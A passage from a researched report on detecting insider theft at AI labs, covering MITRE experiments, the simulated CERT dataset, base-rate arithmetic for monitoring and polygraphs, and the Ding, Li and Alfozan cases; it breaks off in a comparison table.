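A thief and an honest colleague may open the same files, so researchers also need to know whether intention changes how people work. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) reports that the ELICIT project led to an experiment on this question. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment in detail.

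The researchers recruited 61 MITRE employees, supposedly to test anti-keylogging software, and randomly assigned each to one of two roles. In both roles, the employee was short of money and had to research a topic. Some were to take inside information about a sensitive contract to a better-paid job elsewhere, while the others were to help an important team at MITRE and earn a promotion. Participants had ten hours over seven days to do the research on a monitored laptop. Neither they nor the person running the sessions knew what the researchers expected to find.

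The "malicious" group searched more, downloaded whatever they found and mostly handed it over whole, averaging 375 megabytes each. The "innocent" group averaged 69 megabytes because they spent more time selecting and summarising. The malicious group also logged in and out more often and opened saved copies of pages through search engines, apparently to avoid the monitoring.

This is good evidence that intention can affect behavior, because the researchers kept almost everything else the same. It's weaker evidence that a lab could detect thieves this way. The averages don't show how much the groups overlapped, and participants used a separate laptop, so they didn't have to fit the theft around their usual work. Some theft at an AI lab would also look like the innocent group's behavior. For example, a researcher stealing a colleague's unpublished method could condense it into a page of notes,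 which involves the same selecting and summarizing as taking notes for legitimate work.

MITRE repeated the experiment with 150 employees in 2018 and again in 2021, when participants also had to get the information off the live company network. In 2021 it added a third group, malicious participants with deep expertise in cyberattack and defense. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) concludes that anomaly detection and data-loss prevention "were not helpful" for detecting insider risk, but gives no hit rates.

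That conclusion seems to conflict with the results for ELICIT and Facade, which both detect anomalies. The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the difference. MITRE's innocent participants were doing the same unusual task as the malicious ones, so an anomaly detector might flag both groups. ELICIT and Facade had to distinguish thieves from colleagues doing ordinary work, which is easier. A lab needs to distinguish thieves from colleagues doing ordinary work and from those doing unusual work, because some honest researchers will have just changed projects and their activity may look unusual too.

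MITRE later searched the 2021 data for revealing sequences of actions, and only 13 of nearly six million looked potentially useful, according to its *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). Participants had used 24 ways of removing data and 76 ways of avoiding detection or blame, many of which broke no rules. MITRE recommends looking for combinations of risky actions, in any order, before the data leaves, and ignoring late-night work unless it is extreme. It offers its indicators for employers to evaluate in working programs, where there would be far more innocent activity than in the experiment.

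### The CERT dataset

Few researchers can get records from a real company, so most use the CERT dataset, which simulates one. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer explain how they generated artificial data for a research program and discuss the data's limitations.

The widely used version 4.2 covers 1,000 imaginary employees over about a year and a half. *Insight-LLM* (2025), which presents a detector based on a language model, counts 32.8 million actions in it, such as logging in or visiting a website. Seventy of the employees carry out the 7,316 malicious actions. The dataset also gives every employee personality scores, and version 6.2 includes five scripted types of attack, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020). In one, an employee uses a thumb drive to steal data before leaving the company.

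A 2026 audit, *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, tests a language model that scores each employee's day by how hard a written summary of it is to predict. On version 4.2, the detector had an AUC of 0.663. The AUC rose to 0.843 when the score counted only what employees did and left out the text about the calendar and their jobs and personalities, so the original score partly reflected who the person was. In another test, the same actions became harder for the model to predict when the researcher gave the employee someone else's profile. At a lab, two researchers who open the same files could therefore get different scores.

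*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* reports results as F1, which combines hit rate and predictive value into one score, with 1 being perfect. A simple detector produced fewer than one false alarm every two days, but it found almost none of the insiders and scored 0.031. The full system scored roughly 0.7, about 22 times higher. The test dataset, CERT, is simulated, although the paper describes it as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and treats the result as a check on its earlier simulation. The result therefore doesn't show that the system would work at a real company.

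### Why high scores on CERT mean little for a lab

Tests on the dataset probably understate false alarms because its simulated employees are too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the innocent activity in it was generated by random sampling and varies far less than what they see at Google.

Existing detectors do worse on Chimera, a more varied simulation in which language models play employees with their own jobs and personalities. Their average F1 was 0.83 on Chimera's logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT, according to *Dataset and Source Code*, the project's web page. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) says that detectors trained on datasets like CERT often fail on live networks.

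Planted attacks cause a different problem, because researchers can study the scripts and design the detector's features to match them. A detector that counts files copied to thumb drives will do well against a simulated thief who uses one, but it would not detect an insider who changes one line of training code.

Some high scores also come from data leakage, where the detector has information during a test that it would not have in real use. *ADSAGE* (2020) found that the highest AUC reported on CERT at the time, 0.99, depended on knowing whether each employee would later quit. Leakage can also arise when researchers split the data at random. If an insider's activity on Monday is in the training data and their activity on Tuesday is in the test data, the detector may simply learn to recognise that person. *Insight-LLM* avoids training on future data by training on 2010 and testing on 2011,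 but the same simulated employees appear in both years.

Insiders are also far too common in the dataset. They make up 7 percent of employees in version 4.2, compared with about 0.2 percent in the PRODIGAL data, and even the lower figure may exceed the share at a real company. AUC and the false-positive rate do not depend on this share, but predictive value does. *ADSAGE* cites a detector that caught 86 percent of threats on CERT with a false-positive rate of 20 percent, which would mean about 200,000 false alarms per million events. Other artificial datasets have the same problem. In the dataset from *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), 1 percent of log messages are malicious, about 45 times the share of malicious actions in CERT 4.2.

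Despite these weaknesses, a lab can use CERT to find bugs or to rule out a detector that fails even on easy data.

### What a convincing trial at an AI lab would measure

A convincing trial would include the people best placed to cause harm. Google's volunteers looked for information outside their own work, so the test did not cover engineers who misuse files they handle every day. A lab could ask some of those engineers to copy a marked dummy checkpoint, and ask other staff to collect an unpublished method or make a harmless but unauthorised change to a training run. Participants should continue their normal work with their usual AI agents, and some should spread the task over several months. The lab should report results for each type of attempt separately, since a good average could hide a complete failure to detect the theft of ideas.

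A second group should do similar things for legitimate reasons, as in MITRE's experiments. If 20 engineers copy a checkpoint to an unfamiliar destination for an approved project, the lab can see how often analysts mistake them for thieves.

The lab should choose its detectors and set its alert thresholds and daily number of reviews before the trial begins. The analysts should not know who is taking part. They also need to reach their own conclusions, because a system may rank the right person first and an analyst may still accept a plausible excuse. The main results would be the share of simulated insiders that analysts correctly identified, and how many of those they identified before the material left the lab.

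The lab should also record how many innocent employees the analysts investigated, how many hours those investigations took and what jobs the employees had. In the ELICIT test, non-technical administrative staff made up 10 percent of users but accounted for 39 percent of false alarms. The trial should run long enough to include a model launch and a conference deadline, when honest employees behave most unusually. For comparison, analysts could review the same number of people chosen by a few narrow rules, and the same number chosen at random. If an expensive system finds no more insiders than the narrow rules do, the lab doesn't need it.

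Finally, the trial needs many more attempts than the published trials had. If a system finds 4 of 15 insiders, the 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 8 to 55 percent. If it finds 30 of 60, the interval runs from about 37 to 63 percent, which is still wide but narrow enough to distinguish a system that catches half of insiders from one that catches almost none. A lab could reach 60 attempts by running five a month for a year.

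## How many innocent employees are flagged for each insider found?

If one employee in a thousand is an insider, a system that catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff will flag about 12 honest people for each insider it finds. Most people would guess a much better ratio because they would judge a flag by the system's accuracy without allowing for how rare insiders are. Statisticians call this error the base-rate fallacy.

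Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates the fallacy with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test for it is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. In a population of a million, the test flags 99 of the 100 people who are ill and 9,999 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 1 percent chance of having the disease.

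### From hit rate to predictive value

Suppose an organisation has N staff and a share *b* of them are insiders. With a hit rate *h* and a false-positive rate *f*, its detection system flags *hb*N insiders and *f*(1 − *b*)N innocent people. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the predictive value:

predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

N cancels out, so the size of the organisation makes no difference to this figure.

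The calculation is easier to follow in odds. An alert multiplies the odds that someone is an insider by *h*/*f*. With a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an alert multiplies the odds by 80, which is strong evidence by most standards. But if the odds start at 1 to 999, they end at 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12.

Catching every insider would raise the predictive value in this example only from 7 to 9 percent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by 90 percent would raise it to 44 percent. The two older language models tested in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* caught all four planted threats, but one flagged 10 percent of the harmless messages and the other 44 percent. With 1 percent of messages malicious, the formula gives predictive values of about 9 and 2 percent.

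A single accuracy score can hide a high false-positive rate. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on a simulated company. Some models had identical scores for their final verdicts but differed enormously in how many harmless records they flagged at the first stage. A lab choosing between such systems needs to see the false-positive rate separately.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

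The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, or lie detector, which records changes such as a faster heartbeat while someone answers questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists for the US National Research Council, compares two thresholds for failing the test in a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies.

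| | Threshold that catches most spies | Stricter threshold that limits false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Honest employees flagged per spy found | about 200 | about 20 |

Both columns assume an accuracy index (the AUC described in the previous section) of 0.90. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate than that, so the true results would be worse.

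The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but letting everyone pass would be correct for 99.9 percent. Passing the stricter test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing clears a person of suspicion.

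Agencies seemed to prefer thresholds that fail few people. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 percent, had reacted significantly or revealed something of substance during their tests. At the threshold that catches most spies, about 1,400 innocent people would have failed. The committee concluded that most serious spies would pass a program that fails so few people. It thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests even without trying to cheat.

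Failing the same polygraph is much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation, because the base rate of guilt is higher. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail will be guilty, depending on the threshold.

This difference matters for the Pentagon's recent use of polygraphs to find a leaker, the subject of *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, 2026). If one of 50 people with access to a document leaked it, the threshold that catches most spies would wrongly flag about 8 of the others. If investigators tested 5,000 people, the same threshold would wrongly flag about 800. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that the tests can convey more certainty than is warranted.

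### What the weapons laboratories did

The committee made its calculation for the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the issue arose in 1998, when intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count.

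The US Department of Energy began screening about 800 people by polygraph in March 1999. Congress ordered it to cover 13,000 later that year and widened the program again in 2000. Scientists at the department's laboratories objected that the test had little scientific support, and in November 2000 the department asked the National Academies to review the evidence.

The committee considered the laboratories an especially bad place for polygraph screening. Spies there were presumably very rare, and examiners could ask only general questions, such as whether someone had ever revealed classified information, which an employee could honestly be unsure how to answer. False alarms would also do more harm than in most jobs, because nuclear physicists are hard to replace and have few other places to work. The same is true to some extent at AI labs, since few people have experience training the largest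 models.

The department first responded in April 2003 by proposing to keep the program. It argued that it already used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Most public comments were critical, as were the two leading senators on the energy committee.

The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general polygraph screening without a specific cause. Instead, the department would review the security files of staff in certain high-risk positions every five years, and give them a polygraph if the review raised unresolved questions about foreign ties. It also kept the test for investigating specific incidents, for some work with other agencies, and for people it picked at random. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007, while its earlier plan could have covered more than 20,000. A failed test alone could not justify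 punishing someone or removing their access.

The formula supports this change. If the file review works better than chance, the people it flags for a polygraph are more likely to be spies than the average employee, so a larger share of those who fail will be spies. The random tests do not have this advantage, but the department kept them as a deterrent.

### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. An office with a couple of dozen users might generate a million log records a day. If two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, only 20 of those million records are evidence of an attack.

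Under these assumptions, even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70 percent of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58 percent of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, even if the system catches every intrusion. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the system raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

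Axelsson expected the person watching the screen to start ignoring alarms well before that point. No experiments had tested this with intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a warning device when half its alarms are false.

He then compared this requirement with published tests. Every anomaly detector with published results had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high, but some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. The evidence was thin, and the pattern-matching systems did much worse on previously unseen attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false-positive percentages had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown more than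 tenfold. In one of its examples, checking every false alarm would take 147,000 analysts.

Such absurd totals depend partly on what is counted. Network monitors may examine individual packets, the small pieces in which data travels, but according to the same review, the problem is less severe when they examine whole sessions. Similarly, an insider-risk program that scores each person once a year gets very different results from one that scores them every working day.

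### A lab with 3,000 staff

A hypothetical lab has 3,000 staff, 3 of whom are insiders. Over a year, its system has an 80 percent chance of flagging each insider and a 1 percent chance of flagging each innocent employee. The 1 percent is a fairly generous assumption, because *AnyThreat* (2018) lists false-positive rates from 0.18 to 4.73 percent for earlier detectors, measured on data not designed for studying insiders.

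The system flags an average of 2.4 insiders and 30 innocent people, for a predictive value of 7 percent. If Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, is among them, he is hard to tell from the colleague who has just joined a new project. But the lab has narrowed 3,000 people down to about 32, few enough for a small team to investigate carefully.

Real monitoring seldom works on a yearly basis, however. Suppose the system scores everyone on each of 250 working days and has a daily false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. That looks ten times better than 1 percent, but it gives the 2,997 innocent staff 250 chances each to trigger a false alarm:

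2,997 × 250 × 0.001 ≈ 750 false alerts a year

An innocent employee has a 78 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 250) of getting through the year without an alert. The system therefore flags 22 percent of innocent staff, about 660 people, at least once. Keeping that share to 1 percent a year would require a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000.

The 22 percent figure holds only if each day is independent of the others. In practice, someone with an unusual job may set off the system every week while most colleagues never do. There would still be 750 false alerts, but they would fall on fewer people, some of whom would be reviewed repeatedly.

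Assuming each alert takes four hours to investigate, 750 false alerts take 3,000 hours, which is a year's work for one and a half analysts. The actual time could range from ten minutes for a quick look at a log to days for reconstructing what a researcher was working on that week. At two days per alert, the lab would need six analysts. The daily false-positive rate matters even more. At the 1.5 percent that Maloof and Stephens measured for ELICIT, the lab would get about 11,000 false alerts a year and need more than 22 analysts, even at four hours per alert.

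A leading AI lab could afford one and a half analysts. If the system still finds 2.4 insiders a year, the lab spends about 1,250 hours on false alerts for each one, which is worthwhile if that person was about to steal a model. A bigger problem is that an analyst who has closed 300 innocent cases in a row may close the next one too quickly. The harm to the hundreds of honest people whose work someone has gone through is more serious still, and these hours don't include it.

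### A second check

Doctors test for rare diseases in stages. A mammogram picks out people who may have breast cancer, and a biopsy then shows which of them do. An AI lab could likewise follow each alert with a second check, such as comparing the flagged activity with project records and asking the person's manager about it.

Suppose this check confirms 90 percent of the insiders who reach it and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the innocent people who do. The National Research Council explains that if the two stages are independent, their hit rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. The overall hit rate is then 72 percent and the overall false-positive rate 0.05 percent. At the lab with 3,000 staff and yearly scoring, this leaves about 2.2 insiders and 1.5 innocent people, so the predictive value rises from 7 to 59 percent.

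Requiring two separate signals is a large improvement and the best answer to the base-rate problem, but the lab now misses 28 percent of its insiders instead of 20 percent. The rule may be especially likely to miss some kinds of insider. For example, Flynt's simulated company included a careless employee whom the rule would never catch, because the only trace was a password or access key left in a proposed code change.

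It is also hard to make the second check independent of the first. A second analyst who reads the same log will probably find the same activity strange. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 5 percent, only 13 percent of the people flagged by both checks are insiders.

The committee knew of no more accurate test that could follow a failed polygraph the way a biopsy follows a positive medical screening. A lab can check a flagged transfer of model weights more reliably, by finding out whether anyone approved it. If an employee is flagged for unusual reading, the lab may have only the manager's opinion to go on, and the manager may not know why the employee read the material.

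Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies as a compromise between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting is suitable when unusual reading builds up slowly, but not when an upload will finish in ten minutes.

### More data, or less

Collecting more information about everyone can lead a lab to flag more innocent people, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. A system might watch 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching, and flag anyone who matches at least 15. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system counts matches on any 15, and an innocent person matches five on average, so it would flag about 226 of every million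 innocent people.

At that rate, a lab with 3,000 staff would expect fewer than one false alarm. If the lab doubled the number of indicators to 2,000 and kept the threshold at 15, the average innocent person would match ten, and the system would flag about 8 percent of staff, or 250 people. The lab could raise the threshold, but an insider would then have to match more indicators to be flagged. Pollanen assumes that matches are independent, and argues that correlated indicators make such systems even less reliable.

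MITRE's *Our Approach*, a set of principles for insider-risk programs, advises collecting only the data that a decision requires. It recommends against searching social media for potential insiders until someone shows that this can work with fewer false alarms, and gives a similar warning about software used to rate the mood of employees' messages. MITRE considers both more useful after other evidence has identified a risk. This fits the formula, because the base rate is much higher by then.

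Narrow rules, by contrast, lower the false-positive rate by covering very few behaviors. Suppose the rule on weight transfers described earlier raises its five false alarms in a year, and also catches one of the lab's three insiders attempting such a transfer. One alert in six that year is real, but the rule misses the other two insiders if they steal only research ideas.

Monitoring a smaller group raises the predictive value of a flag only if insiders are more common in that group than among all staff. If the 40 people who can move the weights are no more likely to be insiders than anyone else, the lab gets fewer false alarms but the predictive value stays at 7 percent. If one of the three insiders is among the 40, it rises to 67 percent. The stronger reason to concentrate on these 40 people is that they could do the most damage.

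### When an alert is only a question

Security teams can reasonably object that flagging an employee does not mean accusing them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on PERSEREC's research for the Pentagon, recommends following up on flagged employees quickly and without prejudging them. It also recommends promptly removing the flag if there is no threat, so that colleagues who can see the data do not hold it against the employee.

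Some developers of detection software prefer extra false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They attributed this to the base-rate fallacy, but advised against tuning the detector to eliminate the false alarms because that might make it miss real attacks.

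This is sensible when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check and the employee never hears of it. A 7 percent chance that someone is stealing weights easily justifies checking where a file went, but not suspending the person, since the lab would be wrong 13 times out of 14. Cases that nobody can resolve are harder. At one time the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. An organisation that treats alerts as questions therefore needs a rule for closing the ones it cannot answer.

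### Deterrence and the formula

The formula counts only the insiders a system flags, and leaves out people who decide not to steal because they expect someone to notice. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent effect. But the committee was struck by how little research there was on deterrence, and nobody can yet measure the effect.

Deterrence also lowers the predictive value. If monitoring deters half of the lab's would-be insiders, their number falls from 3 to 1.5 and the predictive value falls from 7 to 4 percent. A program that produces mostly false alarms could therefore be deterring almost all would-be insiders or achieving nothing.

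### The number nobody knows

These results depend most on the base rate, which nobody knows for AI labs. The table applies the yearly figures above to different numbers of insiders among 3,000 staff.

| Insiders among 3,000 staff | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Predictive value | Predictive value after the second check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 24 | 30 | 45% | 94% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 30 | 7% | 59% |
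| 1 | 0.8 | 30 | 3% | 32% |
| 0.03 | 0.024 | 30 | 0.08% | 1.4% |

The last row uses the rate for convicted American spies. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* counts more than 200 of them since the Second World War among over 20 million people with clearances, or about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 33 labs of this size would have one insider between them, and the system would flag about 1,250 innocent people for each insider it found. Without a second check, the lab would need about 37 insiders for half of the flagged people to be insiders.

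The espionage figure is probably too low for an AI lab. It leaves out spies who were never caught or convicted, and people who took trade secrets to a competitor. It also comes from a workforce that the government had vetted. But it covers whole careers, while the lab example covers a single year. The figure of three insiders in 3,000 is convenient for arithmetic and may be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

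The ratio also depends on who counts as an insider. The National Research Council pointed out that telling a spouse something classified is probably far more common than espionage. Similarly, many more researchers will paste restricted code into the wrong chat channel than will sell it. A lab that counts all of them as insiders could report a high predictive value for its monitoring even if it has never caught anyone stealing.

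A lab can at least measure its false-positive rate without knowing the base rate. When nearly everyone is honest, a system flags almost the same share of all staff as of innocent staff. In the lab with three insiders, the system flags 1.08 percent of all staff and 1 percent of innocent staff. A security team could therefore run a new detector for a few months without acting on its alerts, count the people it flags, and decide whether it could investigate that many.

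## How were known insiders at AI companies discovered?

xAI found an alleged theft in its security logs 17 days after the event, and OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. Google discovered Linwei Ding in December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying its files. These are among the best-documented insider cases at AI companies, and only Ding's has led to a conviction. None of the published accounts describes an alert that stopped someone in the act.

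### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The March 2024 indictment, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

In June 2022, a young Chinese technology company offered a Google engineer the job of chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined the company's fundraising meetings there. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own AI company, which he presented at an investor conference in Beijing that November. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the files he had stolen to his own computer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's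 *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

Several of these events could have warned Google. Ding's uploads left its network over almost a year, but he allegedly took steps to get them past data-loss prevention. Google's entry records allegedly showed him at his US office in December 2023 when he was in China. Comparing those records with his login location might have exposed this. He had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but according to the indictment, Google did not know he had founded a company.

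Google used Facade, its behavior analytics system, throughout this period, but Facade cannot detect theft that looks like everyday work. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software described in the files he stole, so opening them may have looked normal. Sending them to a personal account was unusual, but data-loss prevention or a narrow rule is better suited to catch that.

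Neither government announcement explains what alerted Google in December 2023. But prosecutors could count the files and give exact dates for the first and last of these uploads, so detailed records must have survived in Google's logs, his personal account or both. Those records helped investigators reconstruct a year of copying that nobody had stopped at the time.

A check of his last 30 days at work would have missed the main run of uploads, which ended more than seven months before he resigned. It would probably have missed the final download too, because he moved those files from a personal account to a personal computer.

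In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison, and the court set sentencing for 1 September. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

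Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding against the espionage charges, but he still kept uploading files for almost a year, and a more careful thief might continue for longer.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

The account of Li's case comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a civil lawsuit against him. No court had tested its claims at that point.

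Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok, the company's main AI model, and had access to parts of all its technology. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in two sales that the company arranged. He received the money from the second sale on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled and tried to hide what he had done.

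He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate saying he had returned all of xAI's documents. On 11 August, a routine review of logs from software "designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration" revealed the copying. He was due to start at OpenAI eight days later.

The software evidently recorded the transfer without blocking it, and xAI does not say that anyone examined the record before 11 August, ten days after Li left. If someone had checked his logs between his resignation and his last day, xAI could have questioned him while he was still an employee and had yet to return his laptop. A log review at resignation works well in cases like this, because the alleged copying took place only three days before he gave notice.

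xAI says it relied on the signed certificate and let him leave without further investigation. A certificate like this is little protection against a thief, who can simply sign it. It is more useful afterwards, in court, and xAI's claims against Li include fraud and breach of that certificate.

The delay also made it harder to recover the files. xAI sent Li a demand letter on the day of the discovery. It alleges that he then changed the password of the main account he had used and later told the company, through his lawyer, that he could not remember the new one. xAI also says it found other accounts that he had not disclosed. Seventeen days is fast compared with other insider cases, but files can be copied again in minutes, and xAI could no longer be sure where all the copies were.

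According to xAI, Li admitted the theft in two meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. xAI therefore calls the facts "beyond dispute" in its complaint. A signed admission would be strong evidence, but this is one party's description of it. The complaint names only Li as a defendant. xAI warns that OpenAI and other competitors could save billions of dollars by using the files, but that does not establish that anyone else received them.

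Early employees of a valuable company often have good reasons to sell shares, and xAI had agreed to the second sale partly because it wanted to keep him. The sales look like preparation in hindsight, and they would have looked more suspicious at the time if xAI had known about the OpenAI job, though many honest researchers also change jobs.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national who has been a legal US resident since 2020, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a meeting room that executives used for confidential discussions, including briefings with government officials. He has pleaded not guilty.

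The table sets out the events that prosecutors allege and what OpenAI might have seen as they happened.

| Date in 2026 | Alleged event | What OpenAI might have noticed then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, their calendars, and where leaders and outside partners meet | The questions, if anyone reviewed them |
| September | He is near the executive room on several days | Camera footage of an employee near a room he had no authority to use |
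| 24 to 30 September | A chatbot account linked to his wife asks for help with a recorder | Probably nothing, since this was not a work account |
| About 28 September | He hides the recorder | Nothing inside the room, which had no camera |
| 30 September | Staff find the recorder | The recorder itself |
| 5 October | He enters the room and looks behind the television | Footage from a camera that OpenAI had since added |

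The dates of the questions come from the news site Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the complaint and press reports about it. Accounts differ on how often cameras recorded him near the room. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports ten days in September, while the Associated Press counted about half a dozen occasions.

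The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says only that OpenAI personnel discovered the recorder, so it is unclear why anyone looked behind the television. If they found it during a routine search of the room, other labs could copy the practice and expect it to work again. But they may have found it by luck, for example while reaching for a cable.

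OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the recorder and identify the employee who planted it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company also put a camera in the room, told the FBI and fired Alfozan. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery.

The questions to the internal tool were easier to interpret in hindsight. Before 30 September, they could have come from a fairly new employee who wanted a room for six people or was planning a visit by a partner. After staff found the recorder, they looked like a search for the best place to put it. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had noticed the questions before the discovery, but the company had not replied when the article appeared.

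An alert for every employee who asks about meeting rooms would be useless. A narrower rule might flag employees who repeatedly ask about the calendars of rooms they cannot book, although assistants, event staff and new managers could trigger it too. It would be simpler to stop the tool from answering, since only executives and their assistants could reserve this room and few other people needed to know who was meeting in it. A locked door would also have helped, because Alfozan was not authorized to be in the room but, if prosecutors are right, walked in.

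### What remains in dispute in the Alfozan case

Evidence disclosed since the arrest suggests that the activity went unnoticed for longer than the two days between the recorder's installation and its discovery. In October, an FBI agent wrote that nobody had been able to recover or decrypt any file on the recorder, so it was unknown whether the device had captured a conversation. Prosecutors have since said that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, along with AI-generated transcripts of some of them, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). If these recordings are what prosecutors say they are, someone had probably been recording meetings before staff found the device.

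Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan uploaded files to an outside storage service and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The allegation and OpenAI's statement could both be true, because a lab has many other kinds of confidential files. If he did upload files, a question for the trial is whether OpenAI's monitoring recorded the uploads at the time.

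A defence motion says prosecutors have admitted to finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, but prosecutors reply that the motion wrongly assumes their investigation is over (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

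Alfozan faces one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November, but prosecutors want the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

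### Comparing the discoveries

| Case | Time from first known act to discovery | What revealed the act | Could vetting have helped? | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, Google | About 19 months | The government's announcements do not say | Possibly, through his long stay in China or his company there | Convicted of stealing trade secrets and appealing; judge overturned the espionage convictions |
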